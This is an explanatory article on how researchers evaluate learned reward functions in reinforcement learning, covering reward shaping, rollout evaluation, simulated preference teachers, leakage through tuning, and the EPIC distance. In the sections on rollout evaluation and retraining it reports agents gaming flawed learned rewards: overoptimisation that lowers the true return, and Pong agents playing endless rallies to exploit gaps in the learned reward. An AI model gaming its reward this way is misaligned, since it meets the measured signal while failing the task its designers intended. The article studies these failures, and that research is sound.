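# Evaluating learned reward functions against ground-truth reward baselines

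## Learned rewards, reference rewards and when two rewards are equivalent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the rule that produces it, the reward function, defines the task. This rule is easy to write down for chess or a video game but not for most practical tasks, so much research goes into fitting a reward function, called a learned reward, to data: recordings of an expert at work, people's choices between two clips of behaviour, or scores. Researchers usually test a learned reward by comparing it with the correct reward in a benchmark, an artificial environment where the correct reward is already known.

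Two reward functions can differ in every number and still make exactly the same behaviour best, or agree to the third decimal place and make opposite behaviour best. A sound comparison has to detect the differences that change which behaviour is best and ignore the rest, and telling them apart takes a few definitions.

### The formal setting

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a tuple (S, A, γ, d₀, T, R). S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. The distribution d₀ gives the probability of each starting state. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

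A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows it produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

g(τ; R) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return. Since chance can enter through both the environment and the policy, a policy is worth its average return, G_R(π) = E[g(τ; R)], and an optimal policy for R, written π*_R, makes this average as large as possible. Regret is the shortfall from that best value:

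Regret_R(π) = G_R(π*_R) − G_R(π)

In an evaluation, R is the benchmark's known reward and π is usually a policy trained on the learned reward. If the best possible policy earns 50 under the known reward and the trained policy earns 42, the regret is 8.

### How researchers learn a reward

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods by the kind of data they use. With demonstrations, the problem goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning: find a reward under which the expert's behaviour comes out well. Many rewards do (a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal), so the methods add an assumption. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert produces a trajectory with probability proportional to exp R(τ), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and looks for the reward that makes the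 recorded demonstrations most likely. With preferences, a person sees two trajectories and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns rewards into choice probabilities,

P(τ¹ preferred to τ²) = exp R(τ¹) / (exp R(τ¹) + exp R(τ²)),

and training adjusts the reward until the recorded choices become as likely as possible. With labels, an annotator judges a single piece of behaviour, for instance whether it reached the goal or how much reward it deserves, and the reward function learns to predict the judgement.

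### The reference reward, and three things called ground truth

The reference reward is the known reward function that a benchmark treats as correct. The designers of a simulator can write this function by hand because they can read off every joint angle and object position and program a formula over them. Yu and colleagues give the example of the walker task in Gym-MuJoCo, a collection of simulated bodies. The task's hand-made reward combines a survival bonus, a term for moving forward and a penalty for control effort.

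Outside benchmarks, such a formula is rarely available, which is why people learn rewards in the first place. Gleave and colleagues point out that even pushing a peg into a hole usually requires a learned reward when the robot has only camera images. They suggest that benchmark creators train one reward on a large body of human data as a stand-in and measure other learned rewards against it. This stand-in has its own errors, so a close match with it is weaker evidence that a learned reward is correct than a close match with a reward that is correct by construction.

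In some benchmarks the reference reward also generates the data. In *DERAIL*, a suite of small diagnostic tasks, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained a preference-based method on comparisons that a program computed from the true reward, and the other methods on demonstrations from an optimal expert. A program that answers in place of a person, called a simulated teacher, costs little and is repeatable, but its answers follow the reference reward in a way that human answers may not. A good result therefore shows that a method can recover a reward from answers that follow it, but not that it can do so from human answers.

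Papers usually call the reference the "ground-truth reward", an ambiguous term that can mean a task metric, a success signal or a dense shaped reward. Suppose a simulated robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The designer cares about how often the cup ends up there, say in 83 out of 100 attempts, and that percentage is the task metric. It scores whole attempts or whole policies and need not be a reward function. The success signal is a reward function that gives 1 when the cup is in place and 0 otherwise. It matches the goal but is hard to learn from, since an agent that never succeeds by chance receives only zeros. Benchmark designers therefore often supply a dense shaped reward, which gives a nonzero reward on most steps. The simplest form is the negative distance to the goal; a fuller version for the arm might add bonuses for touching and lifting the cup.

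The three do not always agree. The walker receives its survival bonus whether it walks or stands still, so a policy can collect some return without covering any distance. Yu and colleagues rightly list ground-truth reward and task success rate as separate measures of a trained policy. When a learned reward disagrees with a dense reference, the error may be in the learned reward or in the extra terms of the reference.

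### Potential shaping

Adding terms to a reward carries a risk, because the agent may learn to collect the additions and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a class of additions that is always safe. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and pay the agent for the discounted change in potential at each step:

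R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R and R′ have the same optimal policies for any Φ. For example, Φ might be minus the distance to the goal, so that a step towards the goal earns more than a step away from it.

The theorem rests on a telescoping sum. Over three steps the additions, each with its discount, are

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps it is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the process runs for ever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to zero. What remains, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, and no choice of actions can change that. Every policy's expected return therefore moves by the same amount:

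G_R′(π) = G_R(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

So the policies keep their whole order, from best to worst, and the regret of each one stays exactly as it was.

Ng and colleagues also show the converse: any other addition may yield suboptimal policies unless one assumes something further about the MDP. They trace some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to additions that lack the potential form. This result concerns the worst case over rewards and environments, so other changes can still be harmless in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one such change, called S′-redistribution. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, so replacing one reward with the other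 changes no policy's expected return. If the probabilities change, the averages can differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution in the training environment can have any average values at the states and actions where a new environment has different transition probabilities.

### Scaling, shifting and the definition of equivalence

Multiplying a reward by a positive number λ multiplies every return by λ and leaves the order of policies alone. Regret grows by the same factor, so a regret of 8 means little until one knows the scale of the reward. Gleave and colleagues combine scaling and shaping into a definition. Two bounded rewards R_A and R_B are equivalent if, for some λ > 0 and some bounded potential Φ,

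R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for all states and actions. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for any starting states and any dynamics.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a form of potential shaping when the horizon is infinite and γ is below 1. If every state has the same potential k, shaping adds γk − k to the reward at each step, which equals c when k = c/(γ − 1). Every return changes by c/(1 − γ), whichever policy the agent follows.

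The argument fails when episodes can end early, because a longer episode adds the constant more times. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a gridworld where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode. The best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 1 to every reward makes each step worth 0, so all policies have the same return. Adding 2 makes each step worth 1, so the best policy avoids the goal for as long as it can.

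Freire and colleagues built a pair of tasks around this weakness. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or enter a terminal state and finish. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should avoid the terminal state, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should enter that state at once. They ran three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from an expert's. Two of the implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. If a benchmark had included only one of these tasks, its ranking of the implementations would have depended almost entirely on whether that task's rewards were positive or negative.

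Potential shaping can also alter the optimal policy in episodic tasks. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the cause is the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which remains when an episode stops after n steps and depends on the state in which it ends. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, but the second has a potential of 10 and all other states have a potential of zero. With γ = 0.9 and one step to go, shaping adds 9 to the worse exit and nothing to the better one, so the agent's best choice flips. Giving every terminal state a potential of zero prevents this, and Skalse and colleagues include that condition in their definition. A constant shift c cannot meet the condition because it requires a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, including terminal ones.

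If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant c to each reward adds the same total to both, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities do not change and the preference data cannot determine c. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that where episodes vary in length, an arbitrary constant can decide whether finishing is desirable. One solution is to let a finished episode continue forever in an absorbing state that gives zero reward, and to include those transitions in the data. The effect is large in practice. In the experiments of *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), performance with the return-based preference formula dropped severely when the researchers removed from a set of human preferences the pairs containing clips that ended early.

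Equivalent rewards have the same best policies, but an agent may find those policies sooner with one reward than with another. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts from value estimates based on the potential. Depending on the potential, shaping can therefore help or hinder learning. Constant shifts can also affect learning. Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in a queueing task that never ends, where the shift cannot change the best policy. Standard Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still behaved substantially differently across the five versions. With a finite training budget, equivalent rewards can therefore produce different policies.

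### Why subtracting one reward from another misleads

A learned reward will often differ from the reference only by these transformations, because the data cannot rule them out. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data would determine in unlimited amounts. If an expert takes better actions with smoothly higher probability, its behavior determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The behavior of an optimal expert reveals less, since any reward with the same optimal actions fits. Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments reveal the most. They determine the reward on every possible transition, because the rate of mistakes shows how large each difference is. This result assumes comparisons between fragments of every length, including empty ones, and choices that obey the formula exactly. Without noise, the comparisons give only an order, which is not enough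 when chance is involved. If A beats B and B beats C, the order does not show whether getting B for certain beats an even chance of A or C.

A method can therefore make the best possible use of its demonstrations and still return numbers that look nothing like the reference. The obvious test, averaging the absolute difference between the two rewards over many transitions, would penalize the method for this. Suppose R is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The reward 100R differs from R by 99 at success, yet it puts all policies in the same order. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R differ by only 0.002 at success, but they order policies in opposite ways, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to the L₂ distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Potential shaping makes the problem worse, because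 Φ can be arbitrarily large without changing the order of any two policies.

The same paper states that, in a given environment, two rewards order all policies alike if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. Gleave and colleagues leave S′-redistribution out of their definition of equivalence, which has to hold under any dynamics. The right definition for an evaluation depends on whether anyone intends to use the learned reward outside the environment where it was learned.

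Researchers have three ways to compare a learned reward with a reference reward without directly comparing their raw values. They can train a policy on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the reference reward or the task metric. They can measure the distance between the two reward functions after converting each to a canonical form that removes the effects of shaping and scale. Or they can compute the returns of a set of trajectories or policies under both rewards and check how closely the two rankings agree.

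## First view: train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the reference

Researchers call this method rollout evaluation. A rollout is one run of a policy through its environment. Gleave and colleagues trace the method back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, and Yu and colleagues describe it as still widely used in 2025.

The case for this method is strong. People learn rewards in order to train policies, so a reward that reliably trains good policies serves its purpose, whatever values it assigns. The method also handles equivalent rewards without extra work, since a competent training algorithm will find the same best policies with either of them. It also weighs errors by their effect on the trained policy. A learned reward may be badly wrong about states that no sensible policy enters, but this does no harm unless the mistaken rewards are high enough to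 make those states worth visiting.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) state the standard in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. If a person's preferences follow some reward function, an agent that learns from those preferences should earn nearly as much of that reward as an agent trained on it directly.

### The protocol step by step

With preference data and a simulated teacher, the procedure usually runs as follows.

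1. The researcher picks a benchmark task and hides its reward from the agent.
2. An untrained policy acts in the environment. The simulated teacher receives pairs of short clips of its behaviour, adds up the reference reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger total.
3. A neural network that outputs a reward for every step learns to reproduce the teacher's choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the network's rewards alone. The improved policy supplies new clips, the teacher compares them, and the cycle repeats until the budget of comparisons runs out.
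5. The researcher runs the finished policy for a number of episodes and averages the return under the reference reward, or counts successes.
6. The same algorithm trains a second policy on the reference reward itself, as a baseline.
7. The researcher repeats all of this with several random seeds, which fix the initial network weights and other chance events, and reports an average with an interval.

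The fitting in step 3 minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ [y₁ log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + y₂ log P(σ² ≻ σ¹)]

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and P is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the network's current rewards. The pair (y₁, y₂) is (1, 0) if the teacher picked the first clip, (0, 1) if it picked the second and (½, ½) for a tie. A comparison adds about 0.1 to the loss if the predicted probability of the teacher's choice was 90%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

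To compare results across tasks, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, divide the score by the baseline:

normalised return = average return of the policy trained on preferences / average return of the policy trained on the reference reward

A return of 42 against a baseline of 50 gives a normalised return of 0.84. This ratio is easy to read, but the baseline is only the return the algorithm reached when trained on the reference, which may be well below the best possible, so a learned reward can score above 1. The ratio also depends on where the reward's zero is set. In a maze task that Gleave and colleagues use, returns are negative and the policy trained on the reference earns −5.19. A policy that did twice as badly, at −10.38, would have a normalised return of 2. If episodes have a fixed length, subtracting a random policy's return from both numbers before dividing removes this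 dependence.

### The first large test, in 2017

Christiano and colleagues applied the protocol to eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, using both real people and a simulated teacher. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, so each experiment required 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

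With 700 comparisons, training on the learned reward nearly matched training on the true reward on every robotics task, but it was less stable. With 1,400 answers from the simulated teacher, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it may have been better shaped, because it gave positive rewards to all behaviour that high rewards typically follow. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they did better.

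The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the method matched or came close to the baseline on BeamRider and Pong. It approached the baseline more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. With 5,500 answers per game from people, the results were similar to or slightly worse than with the same number of simulated answers, and often comparable to those with 40% fewer simulated answers. On Qbert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the racing game Enduro, the agent that learned from people beat the baseline. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, and the people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

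These results are convincing evidence that preferences can replace a programmed reward in simple control tasks. The comparison between people and the simulated teacher is much weaker evidence because each human curve shows a single run, while the curves for simulated answers and the baseline average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. On the Hopper task, one contractor's departure from the usual labelling schedule was enough to make progress irregular.

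### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

A teacher that always picks the clip with more reference reward is more reliable than any person. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref to find out how much methods depend on that reliability. Their simulated teacher follows a fixed routine for each pair of clips. If neither clip earns at least a threshold amount of reward, it discards the pair. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, it declares a tie. Otherwise it draws its answer at random, with the probability

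P(σⁱ ≻ σʲ) = exp(β Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜⁱ) / [exp(β Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜⁱ) + exp(β Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜʲ)]

and then, with probability ε, it reverses the answer. In the formula, rₜⁱ is the reference reward at step t of clip i and H is the number of steps in a clip. The rationality constant β controls how reliable the choices are: at β = 0 the teacher guesses, and as β grows without limit it always picks the larger sum. The γ in this formula is a separate setting from the discount factor of the task. It makes the teacher forgetful, so that late steps count for more than early ones. B-Pref has six teachers, and each of the other five departs from the Oracle in one respect.

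| Teacher | Changed setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always picks the clip with more reference reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | draws at random from the formula, so errs most on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | gives the opposite answer one time in ten |
| Skip | first threshold above 0 | discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | second threshold above 0 | declares a tie when the totals are close |
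| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | gives most weight to the end of the clip |

The Myopic teacher gives little weight to the early steps of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the first step has a weight of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6% of the last step's weight, and the final seven steps account for more than half of the total.

Reward scales differ between tasks, so Lee and colleagues tie the thresholds for Skip and Equal to the agent's current performance. Each threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over the length of a clip. For example, if episodes last 1,000 steps, clips last 50 and the policy's average return is 600, the average per clip is 30 and each threshold is 3.

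The Stoc teacher has no such correction. With β = 1, it picks the better of two clips 73% of the time if their totals differ by 1, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 5. Multiplying the reference reward by five leaves the task unchanged but makes an unreliable teacher nearly perfect. Results with this teacher therefore depend on the units of the reward as much as on a method's tolerance for error, and are hard to compare between tasks.

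Lee and colleagues ran two methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. PrefPPO is their reimplementation of the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer training algorithm. PEBBLE starts with a period of unsupervised exploration and, whenever the learned reward changes, recalculates the rewards of all its past experience. PEBBLE did better in most of the environments. Both methods performed fairly well with teachers that gave correct answers, and often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. (The main text gives the Mistake teacher an error rate of 10%, while a list in the appendix gives zero, which would make it identical to the Oracle. The poor results suggest that the main text is right.)

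On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers led to better policies than the Oracle, so answering every question correctly evidently doesn't set an upper limit on policy performance. A likely reason is that the Oracle has to pick one clip even when the two are almost the same, and the fitting procedure treats that choice as a clear preference.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single teacher may match real human behaviour, and suggest combining several flaws in one teacher. Even a combined teacher would not account for whatever the reference reward leaves out, such as jerkiness in a fast gait, which a person might dislike.

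### How the reference reward leaks into the result

The protocol assumes that the reference reward is used only for the teacher's answers and the final score. In practice, information about it can enter the experiment in other ways, and the result then looks better than anything a user without the reference could achieve.

The reference reward can leak into the learned policy through tuning. Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the number of comparisons per round. If a researcher tries twenty combinations and keeps the one with the highest reference return, they have used the reference both to select the policy and to score it. Part of the gain is also luck. If all twenty combinations were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best score would still be about 1.9 standard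 deviations above the mean, on average. Fresh runs with the chosen settings remove the luck, but the leak remains because a user without a reference reward could not have found those settings this way. Tuning the baseline policy on the reference is acceptable, because that policy is meant to represent training with the reward known.

Choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training, by its reference return can mislead even more. Suppose the reference return climbs to 45 halfway through training and then falls to 20 while the learned return keeps rising, a typical case of overoptimisation. A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the highest reference return will report 45. Someone who could see only the learned return would have trained to the end and ended up with a policy that scores 20.

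Lee and colleagues write that they optimised all hyperparameters separately for each environment, but do not say by which score. For PrefPPO on the robot-arm tasks, they chose among four intervals between rounds of questions and five numbers of questions per round, twenty combinations in all. Christiano and colleagues reused settings that worked well in ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only the exploration bonus in the robotics tasks, which they set ten times lower for Swimmer than for the rest. To limit overfitting, they withheld about 37% of the comparisons from each reward network and adjusted the penalty on its weights until the loss on the withheld comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the others. This method needs no reference reward, so a user with only human answers could do the same. Another honest option is to tune on one group of tasks and report results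 on a different group.

The environment can also reveal information about the goal. In the standard robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about the goal without the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty in the reward, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score display because a network could have read the reward off the screen.

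The reliability of the final score depends on how much it varies across random seeds. Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs, with a 95% confidence interval. This keeps one unusual run from dominating the result, but it can also hide a weakness, because if two runs in ten fail completely, the interquartile mean excludes both. The share of runs that fail may be more useful to someone who intends to rely on the learned reward, so it helps that Lee and colleagues also report the ordinary mean and the full learning curves.

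### Current practice

Researchers still use the protocol, with some additions. Yu and colleagues list training efficiency as a common measure, along with the policy's return and success rate. All three depend on the training algorithm and on chance in the environment, so researchers often also compute a distance between reward functions or inspect the learned reward. Some newer preference methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward network. Researchers can evaluate such a policy with rollouts, but they can't retrain another policy on its reward in the usual way.

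Other researchers evaluate on recorded data. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) learn a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The reward is high for states and actions that the expert visits often. They then train a policy on it with an offline algorithm, which learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. They compare this policy with those from offline algorithms that have the true rewards and from direct imitation of the expert, and call their results competitive on two collections of tasks, D4RL and ManiSkill.

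Offline training makes the test less demanding. Azad and colleagues lower the learned reward for states and actions close to the demonstrations but not in them, and warn that it may still be far too high further away. An offline policy has little chance to reach those more distant states and actions, but a policy that explores could, and Azad and colleagues caution that it might learn the wrong behaviour as a result. Their scores therefore support using the reward for offline training but provide little evidence about other kinds of training.

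### A wrong reward can pass and a good one can fail

Gleave and colleagues object to rollout evaluation because it can pass a wrong reward or fail a correct one. In their example of the first error, the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent follows the same reward to C, the worst of the three states.

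Suppose the reference assigns 10, 5 and 0 to states A, B and C, and the learned reward assigns 10, 0 and 5. A policy trained on the learned reward has a regret of 0 while A is available and 5 once it isn't, because it then chooses C over B. A rollout in the original environment shows only which state the learned reward ranks first. Two of the six possible orders of three states put A first, so both pass. With ten states, more than 360,000 orders pass, one in ten of the total.

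The change in the environment can be smaller than the loss of a state. Gleave and colleagues also describe a small gridworld with two reward functions that have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, the optimal policies differ. Under one of the rewards, the optimal policy then accepts a penalty of 1 on a detour to stay clear of a cell with a penalty of 4.

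How much this matters depends on how the reward function will be used. An error in the order of B and C doesn't matter to a team that wants one policy for one fixed environment, but if the team wants to publish the reward function for others to use, most of it is still untested.

Reinforcement learning is unreliable, so a poor policy may come from a poor reward or from the algorithm's failure to find the best policy for a good one. The baseline helps distinguish these cases. If the policy trained on the reference also does badly, the algorithm is probably at fault. But the algorithm may work well with one reward and badly with the other, even when the two are equivalent. In the queueing task of Naik and colleagues, adding a constant to every reward changed how Q-learning behaved.

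Researchers can often separate the two explanations, with little extra computation, by using the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the baseline. If the baseline scores higher, the other policy cannot be optimal for the reward it was trained on, so training fell short, although the reward may also be wrong. If the baseline scores lower under the learned reward but higher under the reference, the learned reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order, and better training would not correct that.

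### A reward that cannot train a second policy

Most of these methods train the policy and the reward together. The final policy has learned from a long series of rewards, each fitted to the policy's behaviour at that point in training, so the last reward may be unable to produce that policy by itself. Gleave and colleagues found an example in PointMaze, where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Like generative adversarial imitation learning, AIRL trains a policy, the generator, against a classifier, but it also derives a reward from that classifier. One version of the reward depends only on the state, and the other depends on the state and the action. They then trained new policies on each finished reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The retraining figures are averages over nine seeds,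 and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | Generator's return | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The generators trained alongside both AIRL rewards score very well on the reference, and the one from the state-and-action version even beats the policy trained on the reference. But both rewards are useless for training new policies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator takes but fail on the different ones a new policy goes through as it learns, starting from random behaviour.

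Christiano and colleagues had found the opposite problem in 2017. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward covered only part of the task, and later policies exploited the gap. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. A learned reward may fail on policies that are more or less skilled than those that produced most of its training data.

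In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the second kind of failure in preference learning. They used a retraining test, freezing the learned reward and training a randomly initialised policy on it. Earlier researchers had run such tests, including a half-page experiment on Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues, but had not examined what makes the failures better or worse.

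The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner whose reference reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. McKinney and colleagues learned every reward from 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step clips, collected in 50 rounds. They varied only how long the original policy trained in total, from one million to eight million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, with the same algorithm and settings as before. This nested design helps distinguish poor results caused by a bad reward from those caused by an unlucky training run on a good reward. The 50 new policies are not 50 independent tests, though, because they share ten rewards.

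More training made the original policies better and the retrained ones worse, so scoring only the original policies would have ranked the amounts of training in the opposite order from the retraining test. To explain this, McKinney and colleagues looked at the comparisons. In a run with eight million steps, the clips overwhelmingly showed behaviour that was already good, while in a run with one million they covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. The researchers offer the plausible hypothesis that a network trained on few examples of poor behaviour has little basis for ranking the clumsy movements of a policy that has just started training. Adding clips of poor behaviour to the eight-million-step data and retraining would test this directly.

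In a 10 × 10 gridworld, however, more training of the original policy did not noticeably harm the new ones, even though the learned reward moved further from the reference as measured by EPIC, a distance between reward functions. McKinney and colleagues suspect that policies in such a small world either find the optimum or fail completely, so their performance would not decline gradually.

Another cause appeared in a larger gridworld, a 20 × 20 grid split by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and the reward network sometimes gave cells in it a higher value than any cell inside. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues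 averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging lowers the highest false values because the networks make different mistakes in places without data. The original policies performed about the same in both cases, so scoring only them would not have shown the difference.

Supporters of rollout evaluation can accept all of this and test new policies instead of the original ones. Retraining shows whether a reward works without the policy that was trained alongside it. Training in a changed environment, such as the maze with the moved wall, catches some rewards that are right only in the environment where they were learned. McKinney and colleagues concede that neither test is necessary for someone who wants a single policy that works passably in the training environment and will discard the reward. But they think a method that has passed no such test is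 at most a way of learning policies from preferences and should not be called reward learning.

Retraining in changed environments takes a lot of computing time. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing, for a day of training, and that 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36. Five retraining runs would have cost about $125, more than three times as much as the human comparisons. Each retraining run also depends on the training algorithm as much as the first run did, so a good reward can still fail. And each changed environment tests only one change, so a reward that ranks B and C in the wrong order will pass in any environment where the agent can still reach A.

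## Second view: measure the distance between the two reward functions

Rollout evaluation rates a reward by the policies an algorithm trains on it. In a benchmark, researchers can also compare the two rewards directly, because each is a function that returns a number for any transition. They run the same transitions through both functions and measure how far apart the results are, after removing the effects of shaping and scale.

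Measuring the distance doesn't require training a policy, so a weak training algorithm cannot make a good reward look bad. The comparison can include transitions that a well-trained policy never makes, so it can detect a reward that ranks B and C in the wrong order even when the agent can still reach A. Measuring distance is also faster. Gleave and colleagues compared five rewards in PointMass, a task where the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach its centre. A quick version of their method computed all 25 distances in 17 seconds, whereas they estimate that training three policies on each reward would have taken over four hours. Skalse and colleagues add that a distance with an explicit formula, unlike a score from a training run, can be used in proofs about how far a learned reward may be from the true one.

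### EPIC: a canonical form and a correlation

Gleave and colleagues introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, in 2020. They believe it was the first quantitative way to evaluate a reward function without training a policy. It first converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y)]

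X and Y are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and U is a randomly drawn action. The first term in the brackets is the discounted average reward for jumping from s′ to a random state. The second subtracts the average for jumping from s, and the third subtracts the discounted average over all jumps.

To see why this removes shaping, let m be the average potential of a random state. Shaping a reward with the potential Φ then adds the following amounts to the four parts of the formula:

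- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R(s, a, s′)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′) to the average for jumps from s′
- Φ(s) − γm to the average for jumps from s
- γm − γ²m to the average over all jumps

The total is zero for every transition and every potential. The argument works for any distribution over states, as long as X and Y share it.

In a small example, an environment has two states, A and B, and the agent chooses which to enter at each step. All four transitions are equally likely in the comparison, and γ is 0.9. The reward R is 1 for entering B and 0 for entering A. The shaped copy of R uses the potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2.

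| Transition | R | Shaped copy | Canonical form of R | Canonical form of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the shaped copy, the average reward for leaving A is 1.4, the average for leaving B is −0.6, and the average over all four transitions is 0.4. The canonical value for moving from A to B is therefore 2.8 + 0.9 × (−0.6) − 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5.

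EPIC then measures the Pearson distance between the two canonical forms,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is their correlation over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution. Correlation ignores positive scaling and constant shifts, so it removes the differences that the canonical form leaves. The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. In the example the canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.81 and a Pearson distance of about 0.31, even though they put all policies in the same order.

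Because of the square root, small distances require very high correlations. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

In a large environment, researchers estimate the averages from samples. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 transitions for the correlation and the same number of random draws for the canonical form, which takes about a billion reward evaluations. They also tried a more obvious method, which searches all the rewards equivalent to one reward for the closest match to the other. In PointMass, this search gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC's estimate was below 0.001.

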